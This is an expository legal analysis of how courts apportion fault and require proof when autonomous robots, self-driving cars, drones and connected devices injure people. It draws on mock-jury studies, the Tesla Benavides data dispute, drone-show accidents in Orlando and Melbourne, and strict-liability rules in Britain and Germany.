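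| | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant B spread it in proportion to the other shares. Participant C gave the company a smaller share than it had at the start. On a $100,000 loss under several liability, the company would pay $55,000 under A's answer and $30,000 under C's. The most the victim could recover would be $90,000 under A's answer and $75,000 under C's.

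If the company should have absorbed the AI's whole share of the blame, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) moved some blame to the victim or the user. If that share should have been spread in proportion, as in B's answer, 26 of 95 answers (27%) shifted extra blame to the victim or the user. The lower figure is better evidence of a tendency to protect the company, because the higher one also includes people who only scaled up their earlier numbers. But the higher figure is the right one for anybody who thinks a company should answer for its product's errors as it does for its employees'.

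These findings should be applied to robots with some caution. A person who asks a chatbot for a diet plan has a different role from a supervisor who watches a robot on a screen, and a pedestrian may have contributed much less to the harm than the victims in these stories, some of whom had ignored warnings. Mock jurors were also far more willing to blame the AI in the two cases where the deploying company had contributed to the harm. But the same mechanism could easily apply to robots. A juror who thinks "the robot should have stopped" has to assign that fault to someone, and the supervisor is an obvious candidate.

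#### Whether jurors adjust the numbers

Jurors who know how the bars and thresholds work have a reason to adjust their percentages, but few participants moved across a cut-off when Nguyen and colleagues tested this. In the last stage of the experiment, the researchers explained the rules and used a calculator to show participants what each division of fault would mean in money. Of 258 answers given after participants learned about a rule with a cut-off, 10 crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Pooling the four rules tested, the researchers estimated a shift of 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour, with a range from almost zero to 7.6.

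An earlier study by Best and Donohue found signs of such adjustment in real verdicts. Juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely than juries in states without one to put more than half of the fault on the victim. The states' cases and juries may differ in other ways, so the study cannot prove that the bar was the reason.

The participants who did move a victim's share of fault across a recovery threshold seldom mentioned money. In the data-loss case, one assigned the victim 50% of the fault, then 49% after learning about a 50% bar, and gave almost the same explanation both times. Under that bar, a victim with a $100,000 loss and solvent defendants would collect nothing at 50% fault and $51,000 at 49%.

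## Proving what the machine did

A jury can divide fault only among proven causes. If nobody can reconstruct the delivery robot's collision with the pedestrian, the rain and the supervisor both remain possible explanations. The pedestrian has the burden of proof, so the manufacturer doesn't have to show that either explanation is correct. Manufacturers therefore tend to win when an accident is unexplained, as they did in *Payne* and *Mracek*.

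Missing evidence can hurt a manufacturer too. In most American states, a defendant that wants the jury to assign part of the fault to someone else has to prove that person's fault. But evidence against a human is usually much easier to get than evidence about software. In *Benavides*, McGee admitted his inattention shortly after the crash, while the people suing Tesla did not get the car's full crash record until five and a half years later.

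### What the injured person has to show

To win a claim about the robot's design, the pedestrian needs answers to about five questions, and other people hold most of the evidence.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the sensors record? | Camera, radar and laser readings from before the impact | The manufacturer or operator, on its servers or in the robot |
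| What did the software infer? | Lists of detected objects, confidence scores, the planned path | The manufacturer or software supplier |
| Which component failed? | Error logs, update history, maintenance records, the parts themselves | The manufacturer, its suppliers and the operator |
| Did a safer design exist? | Test reports, internal proposals, competitors' products | Mostly the manufacturer, though competitors' products are public |
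| Would that design have prevented the injury? | Simulations, track tests, the supervisor's past behaviour | Experts have to produce it, often from the manufacturer's data |

These records can help show whether the surroundings or the supervisor were to blame. If the camera images show the pedestrian clearly, rain on the lens is no longer a good explanation. If the log shows that the robot alerted the supervisor ten seconds before impact, the case against the supervisor is stronger. The records also need to show how the software interpreted the sensor readings, because it may have misinterpreted them, as Uber's did in Tempe.

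American courts can order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence before trial, but this process, called discovery, can be slow. In a Florida state case over another fatal Tesla crash, the company produced 123,000 pages of testing documents in July 2025, according to CleanTechnica (2025). The judge found that Tesla had acted wilfully or with "deliberate disregard" for two discovery orders from 2023. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) reports that the documents arrived in a format that made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

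The machine itself may also disappear. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) quotes lawyer Mike Nelson, who advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to keep a wrecked car until they know what happened. A pedestrian has no such control over somebody else's robot.

### A cleaning robot and a delivery drone

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) uses invented accidents to examine what an expert would have to prove. In one, a fleet of robots cleans a pedestrian area while an employee monitors several of them remotely. A robot hits a colourful pushchair parked in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner, damaging the pushchair and slightly injuring the baby.

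The study lists possible causes and possible defendants separately. Matched up, with the records most likely to help, they look roughly like this:

| Possible cause | Possible defendant | What an expert would need |
|---|---|---|
| The vision software treated the pushchair as part of the banner | The robot's producer or the vision supplier | Raw images and the list of detected objects |
| An update made the software ignore obstacles it was less sure about | The producer or the vision supplier | Update history and the pushchair's confidence score |
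| A company was late in releasing or installing a fix | The supplier, or the city or contractor running the robots | Release and installation dates |
| The employee supervised badly, or the screen made supervision hard | The city or contractor, or the producer | Supervision instructions and a record of what the screen showed |
| Someone put deceptive stickers on the banner, jammed the sensors or hacked the robot | The attacker, and perhaps a company that left the weakness | Photographs of the banner, raw sensor data and access logs |

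An expert who finds no pushchair on the list of detected objects can show that the robot missed it. If the raw sensor data look normal, the expert can probably rule out jamming too. These findings might support a claim if nobody rebuts them, but the producer could reply that the pushchair had no brake on and rolled into the robot's path. The producer might also show that the same robot stops safely when the light is slightly different. That evidence could also help the claimant, because a robot that misses a pushchair after a small change in the light is not obviously safe.

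In another of the study's accidents, a delivery drone is landing on a windy, cloudy day when a child runs towards it. The drone hits the child, becomes unstable and crashes into a parked car. It may have failed to detect the child, reacted too slowly or lost stability in the wind. The weather may have worsened after take-off, in which case the drone had no system for recognising the problem and the operator failed to abort the flight. A cyberattack is also possible. The potential defendants are the manufacturer, the suppliers of AI components, the delivery company and any attacker.

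An expert would first check whether the drone's list of moving obstacles included the child. If it did, the expert would need records of the wind and the drone's height, planned path and rotor speeds to find out why the drone didn't avoid the child. But some systems use a single model to turn raw sensor data into rotor commands. Such a drone may keep no list of obstacles, and the expert may find only that certain conditions tended to accompany failures. Even the engineers who built the model may be unable to explain a particular decision.

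Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that liability law should ease the victim's burden of proof. Their cases show how hard proof can be, but not how often it is that hard, because the researchers deliberately chose accidents without insurance or strict liability. On the other hand, they assumed that the defendant would hand over its documents, training data and logs, which real claimants can't count on.

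### When experts cost more than the injury

The study calls the cost of this work considerable but gives no figure. Suppose experts charge $400 an hour and need 200 hours to extract the delivery robot's data, study its software and test a better rain sensor, for a total of $80,000. If the pedestrian has a one in two chance of winning $100,000, the claim is worth $50,000 on average, which is less than the experts' fees.

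At those odds, the pedestrian's loss would have to exceed $160,000 for the expected award to cover more than the experts' fees, before paying the lawyer. If several liability limited the manufacturer's share to 20%, the loss would have to exceed $800,000. The break-even loss is the experts' fees divided by the chance of winning times the defendant's share. Blaming the rain can lower the chance of winning and add to the experts' work, and blaming the supervisor can reduce the manufacturer's share.

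Some claims don't need a full reconstruction. A company may settle if there is clear video, and lawyers can reuse expert work if the same robot has injured several people. The pedestrian can also sue the delivery company for careless supervision without examining any code. That would often be sensible, but nobody would then examine the robot's design.

### The missing crash data in *Benavides*

After a serious crash, a Tesla normally bundles its sensor and software data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video showing what the car detected and what its software was doing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and this video in May 2023.

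Tesla found some diagnostic logs and footage from the forward-facing cameras but said it had no snapshot. It had searched its servers for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and both sides inspected them that October. Tesla extracted more log data but no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the entire snapshot from the same hardware and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted having the data all along.

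Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly found the key data within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents. He had objected when Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it held. Moore, the plaintiffs' engineering expert, explained that doing so could start automatic updates and put the snapshot at risk.

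The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Bloom to enter judgment against the company or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused in April 2025 because she did not find enough evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately and the plaintiffs still had three months to prepare for trial. But she found Tesla negligent and ordered it to repay the lawyers' and experts' fees that the missing snapshot had caused. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) makes a more serious accusation than the judge accepted. The October 2025 finding of wilful conduct came from the separate state case.

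#### What the data showed

In the video shown to the jury, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) away, while planning a path through the parked Tahoe. In their request for sanctions, the plaintiffs also said the log data would let them prove the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet (107 metres) away.

At 62 mph, the car would cover 350 feet in nearly four seconds and 170 feet in less than two. A car braking hard on a dry road needs roughly 160 feet to stop from that speed. If the car had started to respond at 170 feet and taken half a second to brake, it would still have hit the Tahoe at about 30 mph. Braking at 350 feet would have left plenty of room. A court therefore needs to know both when the radar first picked up the Tahoe and when the software had enough information to justify braking.

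Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him. According to Electrek, Moore testified that the car's map data marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. That would help the plaintiffs argue that Tesla could have enforced its own limits on where drivers used the system.

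The data did not show why the car shut Autopilot off just before impact, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. No log could prove that the week-long lockout Moore proposed would have prevented the crash. Moore noted that McGee used Autopilot for 84% to 91% of his driving time and typically reset it within a few minutes of losing access, which suggested that he would have behaved better to avoid losing it for a week. Tesla replied that longer lockouts would have changed the pattern of warnings, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that day.

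Moore also relied on undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an empirical study. The judge agreed that the label was wrong but still allowed his opinion, because an expert needs a reliable basis but not certainty. Tesla had also since adopted a similar week-long suspension, which weakened its argument.

The plaintiffs recovered their experts' fees only after they had found the data. Someone with a $100,000 claim might never have paid for the search, and greentheonly told the reporters that Tesla has since tightened access so much that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

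### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Courts have long allowed some injured people to win without fully explaining how the accident happened. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court accepted that barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

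For a jury to infer negligence from the accident itself, the accident generally has to be of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, and the evidence has to point to the defendant, traditionally because the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Even then, the jury usually doesn't have to draw the inference.

This works best for a simple accident, such as a robot left parked at the top of a ramp that rolls down and hits someone. It is harder to use against a manufacturer when the delivery company maintains the robot, another firm updates it and an employee can stop it remotely. It is also harder to use when a robot fails in heavy rain, because even a carefully designed and well-run robot may sometimes do so.

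*Ybarra v. Spangard*, a 1944 California case, offers a way to use the inference of negligence when several parties shared control. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the court let him use the inference against the doctors and nurses together because he had been unconscious and they could explain what had happened. A pedestrian suing several companies that keep their logs private is in a similar position. But courts have seldom extended *Ybarra* far beyond surgical cases, and companies that have never worked together could reasonably object to being treated as a group.

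### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Product liability has a similar shortcut. Under Florida's 1981 decision in *Cassisi v. Maytag*, if a product malfunctions during normal use and injures someone, the jury can usually infer that it was defective when the company sold it. Other states have their own versions. Roland Mracek relied unsuccessfully on Pennsylvania's after a surgical robot stopped working during his operation.

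Claims Journal's *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (2026) describes a recent test of the Florida rule. Robert Hetsler suffered severe burns and lost his hands when his modified Ford Mustang exploded in 2017. He first said he had been asleep in the parked car with the engine running, and later that he had been driving. Experts never established the cause, although one theory was that leaking brake fluid had caught fire. A jury awarded him $103 million in 2024.

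Ford's lawyers suggested instead that Hetsler had been smoking, or that parts added by another company, Roush, might have caused a leak. But experts on both sides testified that Roush had not altered the relevant parts of the brakes and would not have caused a leak. Ford left this testimony out of its opening brief on appeal.

In July 2026, a Florida appeals court explained that it had upheld the award because Ford's arguments were too weak to show an error. It criticised the company for "glossing over the record" and did not decide whether the trial judge had been right to let the jury use the inference. The ruling leaves the inference available in Florida but does little to define its limits.

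Those limits matter for robots. A robot that hits someone in heavy rain may be working as its engineers intended, so a court might not call the accident a malfunction. If the manual rules out heavy rain, the manufacturer will say that the use was not normal. If another company has updated the software since the sale, the accident is weaker evidence that the robot was defective when sold. The inference is much stronger when a robot's arm swings while its controls are set to "stop".

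Ford also suggested that the inference should apply only to machines that run by themselves, such as washers and dryers, although Florida courts have applied it to cars for years. Ford's version might suit people injured by fully autonomous robots, since a delivery robot with no supervisor is more like a dryer than a car. But it would also let a manufacturer avoid the inference by keeping a human at the controls, however little that person could do.

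Even with the inference, Hetsler's case involved more than 40,000 pages of documents. An injured person who can't prove a precise cause may still need experts to show that the weather, the supervisor or a later repair is an unlikely cause.

### Recorders and crash reports

Better records would make these inferences less necessary, but the recording rules in force in 2026 were written mainly for cars. US federal rules do not require cars to have crash recorders, but if a manufacturer chooses to fit one, it must store about five seconds of data such as speed and braking. NHTSA adopted a rule in December 2024 that extends this to 20 seconds, but manufacturers did not yet have to comply in 2026. Neither version requires camera images or a list of what the software detected, so the data could show that a car failed to brake without showing why.

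California requires manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. The data would help someone hit by a robotaxi, but the rule does not cover driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot.

The EU has required crash recorders in all new cars since July 2024. However, the regulation prohibits them from storing information that identifies the particular car or its owner, and lets national authorities use the data only for accident research and analysis. It does not give an injured person a right to the records.

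Reporting duties are separate from recording duties. Since June 2025, NHTSA's standing order has given companies five days to report serious crashes in which an automated or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of impact. These reports can reveal patterns of similar crashes. But a company can report only the crashes it learns about, it can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, and the order does not require it to give an injured person the sensor data.

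After a factory robot accident, US employers must report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24, but the reporting rule does not require anyone to save the robot's logs. An EU machinery regulation due to apply from January 2027 will require some machines to keep data on safety-related software decisions for a year. The EU's AI Act will also require high-risk systems to keep logs, although as of 2026 that duty did not yet apply to robots covered through product-safety law.

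No general US federal rule requires a pavement delivery robot to have a crash recorder. The pedestrian's lawyer therefore has to write to the delivery company and the manufacturer, asking them to preserve the video, the software version and the supervisor's screen records before these are routinely deleted.

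## Drones and damage on the ground

If the pedestrian had been injured by a falling drone rather than a pavement robot, most of those records would have been unnecessary in some countries. In Britain, an aircraft's owner is liable for damage on the ground without proof of carelessness. In Germany, the same rule applies to the aircraft's keeper, roughly the person who runs it at their own expense and controls its use. In most of the United States, the pedestrian would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

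Britain adopted its rule in 1920 and Germany in 1922, when aircraft crashed often. People on the ground gained nothing from the flight, could not protect themselves from a crash and had little chance of finding out what caused it. The same is true of most people hit by a drone today, even one that weighs only a kilogram.

### Strict liability in Britain and Germany

Britain's current rule, *Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76* (1982), covers damage that an aircraft, or something falling from it, causes during flight, take-off or landing. The injured person recovers compensation "without proof of negligence or intention", with no cap and no exception for bad weather. The section sets no minimum weight for an "aircraft", so its wording covers small drones. But it predates them, and a defendant could ask a court to read it more narrowly.

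The main exception is that the rule does not apply if the injured person's own negligence contributed to the damage. On a literal reading, someone who ducks under a barrier to film a drone show cannot rely on strict liability and has to prove negligence. An owner who gains nothing by blaming the wind or the pilot therefore has a strong reason to blame the victim.

Section 76 also affects who finally bears the cost. If the owner hires out a drone for more than 14 days without supplying a crew, the hirer becomes liable in the owner's place. A shop that rents out a drone for a weekend therefore stays liable, even though it had no part in the flight. The owner can claim full repayment from anyone else who is legally liable, such as a manufacturer, but only if the owner is liable solely because of section 76. If the owner's pilot was careless, the ordinary rules for sharing a loss between wrongdoers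 apply instead.

In Germany, section 33 of the Aviation Act makes the keeper of an aircraft liable when an accident in its operation kills or injures someone or damages property. The Act treats all drones as aircraft, according to VEMA's *Drohnen private Nutzung Zielgruppeninformation*, an insurance leaflet. DAeC's *Einführung Luftrecht Modellflug*, a guide to aviation law for model flyers, says that someone who flies the aircraft without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable instead.

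Germany's Federal Court of Justice has called this the strictest no-fault liability in German law because it applies even in cases of force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. In its 2016 decision (reproduced in Omnilex, 2016), the court also said that such strict liability is justified only towards people who have no part in the flight. It therefore protects spectators but may not protect members of the drone crew.

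German law, however, limits the compensation available without proof of fault. For aircraft under 500 kg, the cap is 750,000 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit) per accident, or roughly €900,000. One injured person can receive at most €600,000 as a lump sum. Someone with larger losses has to prove fault to recover the rest, so the parties still argue about wind and pilots in the most serious cases.

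German keepers must also carry liability insurance, even for a 100-gram drone, as BCA's *Thema Drohnen* (2022) explains. Britain requires insurance for drones of 20 kg or more and for lighter drones flown for work, but hobbyists with drones under 20 kg can choose whether to insure them. A British victim of a hobbyist can therefore have a strong claim but recover nothing if the hobbyist has no insurance or money.

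### The Rome Convention and Australia

The Rome Convention of 1952 makes operators of foreign aircraft strictly liable for damage on the ground, so an injured person only has to prove that an aircraft in flight caused the damage. The operator is not liable if the damage results directly from armed conflict, and pays less if the victim was partly at fault. But the convention covers only aircraft registered in one member country that cause damage in another, so it would rarely apply to a local company's drone. Britain, Germany and the United States have not ratified it. The convention caps liability for the lightest aircraft at 500,000 gold francs, or about 33,000 special drawing rights at the usual conversion rate, which would not cover a serious injury.

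The convention also excludes damage that is not a direct consequence of the accident. Australia replaced it with the *Damage by Aircraft Act 1999*, which the country's High Court has read more broadly. In the case it decided, a crop-dusting aircraft struck a power line, which later gave an electric shock to a worker sent to deal with it. According to Mondaq's *Scope of Damage by Aircraft Act considered*, the court accepted that the Act covers some indirect consequences. A delivery drone could bring down a cable in the same way.

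### Negligence and federal flight rules in the United States

A few American states, including New Jersey, still have old statutes that make aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. Courts there would have to decide whether a small drone counts as an aircraft. Most states apply ordinary negligence, because judges came to think that flying was no longer dangerous enough to need a special rule.

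Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules known as Part 107 cover most commercial flights by drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg) and make one remote pilot directly responsible for each flight. The pilot must check the weather and surroundings beforehand and normally keep the drone in sight. Depending on the state, breaking a flight rule can be evidence of negligence or establish it outright. Obeying the rules helps a defendant but doesn't rule out liability.

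Part 107 does not require liability insurance, and FAA penalties do not compensate anyone because fines go to the government. The FAA (2026) can fine a drone operator up to $75,000 per violation, and it reported fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations that broke the rules between 2023 and 2025. It fined one person $20,370 after they flew a drone over people at a Florida music festival and hit a tree. If the drone had hit a spectator, the spectator would have needed a separate lawsuit to get compensation.

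These rules suit a pilot who watches one drone. Delivery companies want one employee to oversee many drones flying out of sight, and for now they rely on a patchwork of waivers and exemptions (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025). In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for such flights, known as Part 108. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, that the final version was still under federal review.

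The proposal would put responsibility mainly on the operating company instead of an individual pilot. The company would appoint an operations supervisor to take overall charge and flight coordinators to monitor the drones. That should make it harder for a company to blame a crash on one employee. But the proposal appears to add no general insurance requirement, and it would leave compensation to state law.

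The FAA's proposed rule could also give drone companies a new way to blame the pilots of crewed aircraft. According to Ryan, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones covered by the rule. If a drone and a light aeroplane collided and the wreckage hit someone's house, the drone company could blame the pilot for failing to yield. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on these provisions.

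### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched a holiday light show with 500 drones beside Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Several collided soon after take-off, and one flew into the crowd and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He had open-heart surgery the next day. The drone weighed 2.18 pounds (about 1 kg), according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

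Nobody could plausibly blame the weather. The NTSB recorded a clear night, visibility of ten miles and a wind of 6 knots. Its final findings, published in September 2026, instead describe a series of mistakes in setting up the show, as reported in WDBO's *NTSB* (2026):

- The pilot placed the centre of the show about 5 metres from the correct position, so the system assigned drones to the wrong flight paths.
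- The show's heading was wrong by about 7 degrees, which moved the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators.
- When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones.
- Sky Elements had tightened the buffer on its geofence, the virtual boundary around the flight area, from 5 metres to 1 metre 12 days earlier, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting.

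A seven-degree turn moves a point 150 metres from the centre by about 18 metres, yet a person looking at the whole show on a laptop could easily miss it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show correctly. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal procedure for a second person to check the critical settings. The company has since introduced one. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, so that change may not help the boy's family much.

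His mother, Adriana Edgerton, sued in August 2025. According to FOX 35's *Florida mom of boy hurt in Lake Eola drone show mishap* (2025), she alleges that Sky Elements lacked trained staff and adequate safety features, and that the city hired a company whose drones had malfunctioned before. She also alleges that UVify, the manufacturer, supplied the drones without reliable geofencing or emergency shut-off, and that the Latvian company SPH Engineering supplied inadequate control software. News 6's *Mother of boy injured in downtown Orlando holiday drone show sues city* (2025) adds that the drones should have flown almost entirely over the water.

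Each defendant can blame someone else. UVify and SPH can argue that their products followed the instructions they received. The NTSB's findings support that defence, although the family could answer that good software would compare the drones' planned and actual launch positions and prevent takeoff if they differed. The city can say that it relied on a specialist company with FAA permission to fly. Sky Elements is in a weaker position because it is probably liable for its pilot's mistakes, and the FAA suspended a pilot's licence over several safety violations at the show.

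Florida uses several liability, so each defendant owes only its own share of the damages. If the boy's losses came to $1 million and a jury put 60% of the fault on Sky Elements, 25% on the city and 15% on SPH, Sky Elements would owe $600,000 and SPH $150,000. The city's share would be $250,000, but Florida law limited an individual's claim against a city to $200,000 unless the legislature approved more. Without that approval, the family could collect at most $950,000, or $800,000 if it failed to enforce the judgment against SPH, which is in Latvia.

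Under the British rule, the family could claim the whole $1 million from the drones' owner if the boy was not negligent. The wrong heading, the outdated setting and the two drones that missed the update would matter only if the owner tried to recover some of that money. In Germany, a child with €1 million in losses would receive at most €600,000 under the strict rule and would have to prove fault to get the rest.

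### Wind, interference and pilot error

Wind brought down drones in Melbourne on 14 July 2023. A company launched 500 over Victoria Harbour and lost 427 in the water. The drones could fly safely in winds of up to 15.6 knots, according to *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, a report by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. The swarm met wind of more than twice that speed.

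The pilot had measured wind of 12 to 14 knots on the ground and had told the copilot that nobody had tested for gusts at the height at which the drones would fly. The client was pressing for a decision, and at 6:17 pm the pilot sent word that the show could go ahead. The first drone took off at about 6:30 pm, and fifteen seconds later 45 drones were showing errors. About half a minute after the swarm began moving out over the water, the pilot ordered it to hold its position, but the first attempt failed because the pilot had not selected any drones.

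The control computer displayed the wind speed at the drones' height throughout. The pilot didn't know it did this, and the operator had no procedure for checking that pilots knew the software. The software did not sound an alert when the wind went over the limit. The manufacturer told investigators that such an alert was technically possible and that it was considering one.

In a negligence case, the pilot, the operator and the manufacturer could each use these facts to blame the others. All three could also blame the wind, although a gust over a harbour in winter is foreseeable. A spectator would need an expert to establish whether an alert would have persuaded the pilot to cancel the show. If strict liability applied to the drones, the spectator would have to prove only that a falling drone caused the injury.

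Radio interference and lost satellite signals can be harder to investigate because they may leave no physical trace. The ATSB considered whether someone had fed the Melbourne drones false satellite positions, but rejected the idea because the positions on the control computer matched security camera footage. A private claimant might never obtain both records. Interference does happen. In Hong Kong in 2018, 46 show drones fell into the harbour, and the organisers blamed jamming of the satellite signals.

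Here is how the arguments typically play out under the two approaches:

| Suspected cause | Dispute in an American negligence case | What remains under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Whether a forecast or test flight would have revealed the danger | The owner or keeper pays and usually bears the loss |
| Radio interference | Whether the operator should have expected it, for example from a crowd's phones | The owner or keeper pays and can pursue whoever caused it |
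| Lost satellite signal | Whether the drone should have had a backup or a safe way to land | The owner or keeper pays and can claim that the manufacturer left one out |
| Pilot error | Whether a competent pilot would have prevented the crash, and whether the design made the error likely | The owner or keeper pays, and the error weakens its claim against the manufacturer |

The table assumes that the injured person was not at fault.

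### Delivery drones

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones fell from roughly 200 feet (60 metres) during trials in light rain at an airport in Oregon. Investigators found that faulty readings from the drones' laser sensors had caused the software to register a landing and cut the motors. A recent software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain. In a lawsuit over such a crash, Amazon could blame the weather and the victim could blame the update.

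On 1 October 2025, two more MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Amazon briefly stopped deliveries in the area, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. A crane is temporary and may not appear on a map, so Amazon can at least argue that the surroundings were to blame for the first collision. That argument is much weaker for the second, because a company that has just lost a drone on a route has reason to stop sending others along it.

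Amazon both designs and operates the MK30, so strict liability for the operator would reach the designer in a single claim. In Orlando, the show company, the drone manufacturer and the software supplier were separate, as is the case for most small drone businesses.

### What operator strict liability achieves

The injured person benefits most, because they no longer have to separate the pilot's mistake from a gust or a software error. Instead, the operator has to do the expert work described in the previous section, such as recovering a delivery drone's planned path and rotor speeds. This is sensible because the operator usually has the logs, knows the pilot and has a contract with the manufacturer. With compulsory insurance, the victim also has a good chance of being paid before the companies resolve their dispute.

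Strict liability also gives operators a reason to fly less in doubtful conditions, because they pay even for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. A drone show company deciding whether to launch on a windy evening must therefore weigh its fee against the full expected cost of injuries.

The rule can be harsh on a careful operator, who pays even if a stranger jams its drones' satellite signals, and who may never find the person responsible. But the victim is no better placed to find the jammer. The rule was designed for crashing aeroplanes and may not suit a 100-gram toy, though a drone that light should usually cause small claims that are cheap to insure.

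### Operators nobody can find and manufacturers nobody sues

Strict liability doesn't help a victim if nobody can identify the drone's operator. The United States requires most registered drones to broadcast an identification signal, but hobbyists generally don't have to register a drone weighing less than 250 grams. Even if a drone broadcasts an identification number, someone hit by it would need the police or the FAA to match that number to a name if the drone flies away. Britain and Germany have funds that compensate victims of unidentified or uninsured drivers, but these funds don't cover drones.

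The manufacturer may also avoid paying. An operator's insurer may pay $100,000 after a crash and then find, like the pedestrian in the previous section, that a 50% chance of recovering the money doesn't justify $80,000 in expert fees. If the pilot also made a mistake and the manufacturer would probably owe only 30%, the claim is worth $15,000 on average. The operator may also have given up its right to sue in the purchase contract.

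The injured person has received compensation by then, but the manufacturer still has little legal reason to add something like the missing wind alert.

An insurer that has paid for 20 similar crashes of the same drone model can spread $80,000 in expert fees over $2 million in claims, which an individual victim cannot do. It can also charge more to insure that model, which gives operators a reason to buy a different one. These measures work best for popular drones with a recurring fault, and much less well for a rare model or a new software update that has caused only one accident.

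## Connected devices, remote control and hacking

Thermostats, pacemakers and cars increasingly belong to the Internet of Things, the network of everyday devices that sense, act and communicate online. A manufacturer can change such a device with a software update, even after its owner has used it safely for years, and a hacker who gains access can often change it too. When someone is hurt, the manufacturer can blame the hacker (an environment defence) or an owner who chose a weak password or skipped an update (a human-in-the-loop defence).

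### How the harm arises

The most familiar danger is a security flaw. Peck, in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution*, describes how in 2015 two researchers took control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee's wipers, screen and transmission on a public highway, while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving. Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles to improve their security. A flaw in more than 400,000 pacemakers led to a recall in 2017, although there were no known attacks on patients.

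Other dangers need no hacker. Crootof (2019), in *The Internet of Torts*, collects cases in which a company's own software or decisions made a device fail:

- **An update breaks a function.** In January 2016 a software fault drained the batteries of Nest thermostats and left some homes without heating. Nest traced the fault to an update it had sent the previous month.
- **A company withdraws a service.** In 2016 the company behind Revolv, a hub that controlled other household devices, ended its support, and the hubs became useless.
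- **A company disables a device remotely.** Some American car lenders fit a switch that stops the engine from starting, and use it within days of a missed payment. Borrowers reported that they could not take children to an emergency room and that cars had shut down while idling at a junction. One man said his car kept shutting down even when he was up to date with his payments.

Most of these examples come from press reports, so they give a sense of what can go wrong but not how often it does.

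How the company's action led to the injury affects how hard the case is to win. Causation is fairly simple to prove if a company switches off an implant and the patient collapses, or if someone relied on an alarm that stayed silent. In 2016 a man sued Dexcom after he passed out at the wheel from low blood sugar and crashed, alleging that his glucose monitor had failed to warn him. Causation is harder to prove when a lock opens and a burglar walks in, because the burglar did the harm.

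### What the user agreed to

A company's terms of service often limit what it will pay. When Crootof wrote, the terms for Amazon's Alexa voice service capped liability at $50, and Nest's limit was twice what the customer had paid. Uconnect, a system in Fiat Chrysler cars, warned drivers that they might be unable to call 911 during a software update. A customer who disliked Nest's automatic updates had no remedy except to stop using the product.

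These clauses are hard to enforce when someone is physically hurt. Under the commercial code that nearly every American state has adopted, courts presume that a clause limiting compensation for bodily injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, and they rarely uphold one. Louisiana, Montana and Virginia go further and refuse to enforce advance waivers of liability for physical injury. In Britain and the EU, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its product liability to an injured consumer.

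But the American presumption does not cover property damage, and Crootof doubts that courts will readily apply it when a device injures someone indirectly, for example by leaving a driver stranded. A connected device is also partly a service, and the code mainly covers goods. If a court decides that the customer was really buying the service, the customer may also lose the implied promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use.

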